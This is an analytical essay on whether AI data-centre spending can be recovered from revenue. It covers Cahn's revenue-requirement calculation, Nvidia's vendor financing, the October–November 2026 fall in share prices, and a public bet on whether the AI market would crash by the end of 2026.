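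Most of Anthropic's net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026 is an accounting effect. Investors hold notes that they can convert into Anthropic shares, and when those notes become more valuable, Anthropic has to record the increase as a loss. The operating result is more informative. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. Computing and infrastructure costs rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 percent, which implies a total of nearly $19 billion for the nine months, more than half of revenue. Anthropic has also committed to spending $895.4 billion in future, almost all of it on computing. That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Dario Amodei has suggested that the company will need $1 trillion of revenue a year within a few years, according to The Business Times'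 *The trillion-dollar question hanging over AI*.

Figures for OpenAI are less reliable. The newsletter A Letter a Day (2026) gives revenue of $5.7 billion for the first quarter of 2026, but that figure is second-hand and unaudited. Such figures can be roughly right. In July Cahn repeated a rumour that Anthropic's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was $60 billion, and the third-quarter revenue that Anthropic later published comes to $68 billion a year.

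Much of the money ends up at Nvidia, which designs the chips. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October, more than twice as much as a year earlier. It also reported a net profit of $65.3 billion for the quarter, almost twice Anthropic's revenue for nine months.

### Cahn's calculation

Sequoia Capital's *AI's $600B Question*, which Cahn wrote in June 2024, estimates how much customers must eventually pay for AI to justify one year's spending on data centres. Cahn takes Nvidia's sales at a yearly rate and doubles them, because chips are only about half the cost of a data centre. The rest goes on things like energy, buildings and backup generators. He then doubles the result again, because he assumes that the companies using the computing power need a gross margin of 50 percent, which means that computing takes half of their revenue.

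| Step | June 2024 | July 2026 | Nvidia's latest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's sales at a yearly rate | $150 billion | $375 billion | $430 billion |
| Doubled for other data-centre costs | $300 billion | $750 billion | $861 billion |
| Doubled for customers' margins | $600 billion | $1.5 trillion | $1.72 trillion |

The last row is the revenue that one year's data centres must bring in over their whole working life, though people often misread it as revenue needed every year. Companies build more data centres each year, so the requirements add up. By July 2026, Cahn put the total since ChatGPT's launch at about $3 trillion. If spending stayed at its present level, yearly revenue would eventually have to reach the full $1.72 trillion.

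In 2024 AI revenue was far less than needed. Cahn found a gap of $500 billion even after generously assuming that Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta would each earn $10 billion a year from AI and a longer list of other companies $5 billion each. OpenAI, by far the largest seller of AI products at the time, had revenue of $3.4 billion.

The first doubling was well supported in 2024, because Nvidia had published the same ratio, but it may now be too low. Cahn notes that memory has become much more expensive and that Nvidia's sales exclude other makers' chips. He checks his July result by doubling the hyperscalers' $750 billion, which also gives $1.5 trillion. The two results match partly by coincidence. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), hyperscalers accounted for only $60.1 billion of Nvidia's latest data-centre sales.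 The other 44 percent went to customers whose data centres the $750 billion leaves out, so total spending is probably well above either estimate.

The second doubling depends on what counts as success. The podcaster Dwarkesh argues in *Thoughts on the AI buildout* that AI is not a bubble in the short term if data centres merely earn back their cost over their lifetime. By that test, the present requirement is $861 billion instead of $1.72 trillion. But that would leave nothing to pay the people who develop the models, or to reward anyone for the risk. With a margin of *m*, customers have to pay the cost divided by (1 − *m*), so a margin of 25 percent gives $1.15 trillion. As a rough check, Anthropic's accounts show that computing and infrastructure took about 56 percent of its revenue, which would put the requirement at about $1.5 trillion. Cahn's 50 percent margin therefore looks reasonable,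 perhaps even low, since the cloud companies that rent computers to Anthropic need a margin too.

The calculation also leaves out the return investors expect for waiting five years for their money. If the hyperscalers are to earn as much on AI as on their existing businesses, econjared's estimate rises from $2.4 trillion to $3.8 trillion.

How long they can wait depends on how quickly the chips lose value (depreciation). A company that pays $60 billion for chips records a cost of $10 billion a year if it expects to use them for six years, or $20 billion a year if it expects to use them for three. It spends the same cash either way, but its early profits look much better if it assumes the longer life. Technology companies generally assume five to six years. In 2024 Cahn thought investors were overestimating how well chips would hold their value, because Nvidia's next model would offer 2.5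 times the performance for 25 percent more money, or twice as much computing per dollar. Unless computing is scarce, the owner of an older chip must then charge roughly half as much rent to compete. Data centres must earn about $290 billion a year to bring in $1.72 trillion over six years, or about $570 billion a year to bring it in over three.

Supporters of the boom often compare data centres to railways, which carried passengers long after many of their first investors had lost money. Cahn accepts part of the comparison, but a railway between two cities has few competitors, while many companies rent out nearly identical computing power by the hour. As with airline tickets, competition can push the price down to little more than the running costs, which would benefit users at the expense of the data centres' owners.

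Even a large shortfall would therefore not show that AI is useless. A firm that saves $1,000 a month with a $20 subscription adds only $20 to the revenue in Cahn's calculation. He tests whether investors will get their money back, and he wrote in 2024 that a failure would mainly harm them.

### Sellers who finance their customers

Part of the industry's revenue comes from what critics call circular deals, in which a company invests in a business that then becomes a significant customer (Bloomberg Government, *Circular AI Deals Threaten to Trip Transfer Pricing Rules*, 2026). Cahn's *Circular Deals & Supply Chain Dynamics* (2025) describes several. Nvidia said that it would invest $10 billion in OpenAI for every gigawatt of new data centres, up to ten gigawatts. Gigawatts measure how much electricity a data centre can draw, and one gigawatt of data centres costs at least $40 billion to build.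 Nvidia could therefore supply up to a quarter of the money and get much of it back as orders for chips. Nvidia also promised to buy computing capacity that CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia's chips, cannot sell to anyone else.

Marginal Revolution's *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* (2025) quotes the economics writer Noah Smith on two fears about such deals. One is that they inflate revenue and mislead investors. In the simplest case, two startups secretly agree to buy advertisements on each other's websites, and both report higher revenue without gaining a real customer. This practice, called "round-tripping", can be fraud. AI Now Institute's *Investigate Circular Spending Deals Across the AI Supply Chain* calls on the US government to establish where AI companies' deals become fraudulent.

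The deals Cahn describes are better understood as vendor financing, in which a seller helps its customers to pay. OpenAI uses the chips it receives to serve paying customers. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75 percent, so chips it sells for $10 billion cost it about $2.5 billion to make. If it invests $10 billion in a customer and all the money returns as orders, Nvidia has in effect exchanged chips that cost it about $2.5 billion for shares priced at $10 billion. It reports $10 billion of revenue, but no outside money has come in. The shares are a bargain if the customer succeeds, but if it fails, Nvidia loses both its investment and that customer's future orders.

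Smith's other fear is this shared risk. The European Central Bank has also warned that such links make AI companies' debts harder to assess, as The Standard (2026) reports.

Circular deals cannot close the gap Cahn calculated, because he counts only payments from final customers. They also don't explain most of the boom. The hyperscalers buy more than half of Nvidia's data-centre chips and have large profits from older businesses, and Anthropic has more than 11,900 customers who each paid it at least $100,000 over a year. Circular deals are a much more serious worry for small cloud companies such as CoreWeave, which depend on a few partners and on borrowed money.

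### Seven weeks of falling prices

The Nasdaq, an index dominated by technology companies, peaked on 6 October 2026. Two days later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's projected annualised revenue was $20 billion lower than some investors had expected. *The Month That Rocked the AI Trade and Rewired Wall Street*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, treats this as one of the first signs of trouble. In September, AI companies had sold $13 billion of high-yield bonds, the kind that riskier borrowers issue, but that market then practically closed. By 15 October, a CoreWeave bond yielded over 10 percentage points more than US government debt, a level at which traders start to call a bond "distressed".

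The Democrats won the midterm elections in early November. On 5 November the Nasdaq had its worst day in almost two years, and shares lost about $2.5 trillion in value. They partly recovered the following week. On 12 November, Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia after disclosures of personal behaviour that broke the company's code of conduct. Nvidia lost $573 billion of market value in a week, a record for any company.

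Anthropic began trading on 19 November, after raising $91 billion. The next day the Nasdaq fell 5.28 percent and lost all its gains for the year, according to the AFP report in The Standard. Fakti (2026), a Bulgarian news site that summarises American press reports, reports a fall of almost the same size, but over the whole week. AFP's version is more plausible, since Nvidia fell 14 percent in a single session.

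Reports of Anthropic's share price also seem to conflict. Fakti reports that the shares fell 8.5 percent to $88.91 from an offer price of $83, but $88.91 is more than $83. The shares must have closed at about $97 on their first day and lost 8.5 percent on the second. Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* reports that they were well below $83 on 25 November. Investors who bought at the offer price therefore had a gain after two days of trading and a loss less than a week later.

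By 20 November, the S&P 500 was 11.6 percent below its October peak. In the internet crash, it fell nearly 15 percent from its peak to the end of 2000. Suppliers to the AI industry fell much further. Nvidia was 48 percent below its 2026 high, the memory maker Micron had lost 53 percent, and Oracle was down 60 percent for the year. But these losses depend heavily on the starting point. Micron had nearly quadrupled in three months before it fell, so anyone who had bought before that rise still had a large gain.

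Good news did little to support share prices. HPE, which makes AI servers, raised its revenue forecast, but its shares fell 16.3 percent on 24 November. Shares in its rival Dell were down 7.2 percent the next day, even though Dell had raised its forecasts for the third time that year. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that Nvidia's board said on 17 November that it did not intend to reinstate Huang. The board then rehired him, which lifted Nvidia's shares, but the gain soon faded.

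In Bank of America's November survey, fund managers who thought that companies were overinvesting outnumbered those who thought the opposite by a record 38 percentage points. Stringham adds that 52 percent expected at least one of the largest providers of AI infrastructure to announce a spending cut within six months. That expectation helps explain why suppliers' shares fell further than their customers' shares, because Nvidia loses chip sales when Microsoft decides not to build a data centre. But the managers may partly have been reacting to the fall in share prices, so the survey is not independent evidence that the fall was justified.

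### Causes that have little to do with AI's abilities

The doubts about OpenAI's revenue and the trouble in the bond market came before the elections and Huang's resignation, so the two later events can't have started the fall, though they probably made it worse.

Debt matters because many of the smaller companies cannot pay for data centres from their profits. When investors sell a bond, its price drops, so its fixed payments give the next buyer a higher yield. The yield on CoreWeave's bond reached almost 18 percent on 25 November, roughly what a new lender would demand. Suppose a company borrows $1 billion for chips and repays it in six equal yearly instalments. At 8 percent interest it pays about $216 million a year, and at 18 percent about $286 million, about a third more. A data centre that would have been profitable if financed in September can therefore lose money if financed in November,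 even if its computers do the same work.

Hedge funds made the market more fragile because so many had bought the same shares. In the summer of 2026, AI hardware made up about 40 percent of the portfolios of Morgan Stanley's hedge-fund clients. When some funds sold, prices fell, and others then had to sell to limit their losses. The part of the fall caused by this selling reflects how hedge funds had invested and is not evidence about language models.

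The elections led investors to expect tougher regulation of AI, and voters in many places voted on measures to restrict data centres. Such restrictions could slow progress by making computing power scarcer, but they are not evidence that existing models are weak. Someone might even vote for them out of fear that AI is powerful. Huang's departure is also irrelevant to AI's abilities, and Nvidia published record results five days later.

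Doubts about returns are the only reported cause that bears directly on how useful AI is. If OpenAI earned less than expected because customers found its products disappointing, that would be evidence for the sceptics. But a company can also miss a forecast because customers chose a rival, or because it had to cut its prices to compete with cheaper Chinese models. In either case, its products may be as useful as people hoped but less profitable.

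Anthropic's filing contains a better measure of usefulness, net revenue retention. It was about 900 percent, meaning that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. Hype alone is unlikely to explain such an increase, but the figure is Anthropic's own, and some buyers may be spending freely to meet targets for AI use, as He's software company did.

### Better models and lower share prices

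AI companies continued to release stronger models while share prices fell. In late October, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon. It topped a new version of a leading benchmark index only two weeks after its predecessor appeared, but outsiders could not yet use it (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #192*). By 19 November, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, and the two models scored equally on Epoch's Capabilities Index. Mowshowitz (2026, *AI #195*) also reports that early feedback from Astra's users was unpromising, so the gain in everyday use may be smaller than the scores imply.

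In *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage*, written on 30 November, Cahn (2026) argues that the foundations of AI "have never been stronger" and that the market is falling because investors have realised that the capital spending is unsustainable. He thinks people confused the data-centre boom with AI itself. He lists recent advances in AI, such as the ability to design chips and circuit boards and do PhD-level battery research. He expects the market to keep falling.

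Cahn has a financial interest in this view. He invests in young companies, many of which rent computing power and would benefit if an oversupply made it cheap. His pessimism about data centres and his optimism about what people build with them both suit an investor in his position. He also has ties to two of his examples. Sequoia has announced a partnership with the battery company Form Energy. YesPress' *The $600 Billion Question Nobody Wanted to Answer* lists Juicebox, whose product he says improves with every new model, among his earlier investments. Nobody else can check his claim that he sees such evidence six months to a year before the market does.

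Some of the article doesn't help Cahn's business, though. He warns that many AI startups will have to accept much lower valuations or go bankrupt, because they spend most of their money on chips and cannot save money by laying off staff. He has also changed his mind about the technology. In *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* (2025), he wrote that progress in new models had tapered off and that only AGI would justify companies' proposed investments. Benchmark results since then support his change of view better than his own list does, because they don't depend on demonstrations he saw in private.

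The fall is good evidence against October's valuations and against the claim that any AI-related share was a safe purchase. The market analyst Adam Sarhan says in The Standard that the bubble has "already deflated". Some sceptics will go further and see the fall as proof that AI was hype all along. Their argument is reasonable, because investors study these companies closely, lose money when they are wrong, and now expect less. The fall would also be some evidence against AI's abilities if investors had sold because the technology had stopped improving or customers had stopped buying, but neither had happened by late November.

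Share prices reflect expected profits, and an investor can expect AI to change the world without expecting Nvidia to keep most of the profits. The investor Stan Druckenmiller said in October that AI was one of the biggest technological shifts ever and not a bubble, but he had reduced his fund's holdings and thought competition would eventually cut Nvidia's profits. The Week's *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?* (2026) quotes a similar forecast from the investor and writer Ruchir Sharma, who expects AI to advance even as the speculative frenzy fades.

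If the fall leaves companies short of money for chips, capabilities might level off in 2027 or 2028. The shortage of money would be at least part of the reason, but people would be tempted to conclude that the sceptics had been right about the technology.

### A bet on a crash

In mid-2025, Remmelt and Marcus announced on the Effective Altruism Forum that they had bet on whether the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. Remmelt staked $5,000 on a crash against Marcus's $25,000, which implies about a 17 percent chance of a crash. Remmelt put the chance at about 25 percent and Marcus at about 4 percent. By their own estimates, Remmelt would gain $2,500 on average and Marcus $3,800.

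They defined a crash by revenue, because revenue figures are easier to verify and less open to other explanations. To count as a crash, a downturn has to meet at least two of three conditions. The table compares these conditions with the latest figures.

| Company | Condition for a crash | Reported revenue |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Below $1.6 billion in 2025 or 2026 | $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 alone |
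| Anthropic | Below $400 million in 2025 or 2026 | $4.59 billion in 2025 |
| Nvidia (data centres) | Below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026 | $107.6 billion in the latest quarter |

Remmelt will almost certainly lose the bet, even though the combined market value of the seven largest technology companies fell by more than $4 trillion in six weeks. Nvidia's data-centre sales would have to fall by 92 percent to meet the bet's condition for the company, but Nvidia forecasts higher revenue for the quarter that ends in January. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was more than eleven times the limit the bet set for it.

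His reasoning was better than his bet. He thought that AI companies were spending too much on data centres for products that were becoming interchangeable, and that a crash would most plausibly reduce investment while subscription revenue largely held up. That is close to what happened in October and November, but he had accepted conditions for the bet that measure revenue, which he expected to survive a crash. He also allowed until 2029 for the crash, three years beyond the bet's deadline.

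He might have won with a different definition. The semiconductor sector fell 43 percent after doubling, which most people would call a crash. The S&P 500 fell 11.6 percent, well short of the 20 percent that investors usually require for a bear market. Bets on chip makers' shares, the whole market and AI revenue would therefore have had different winners that autumn.
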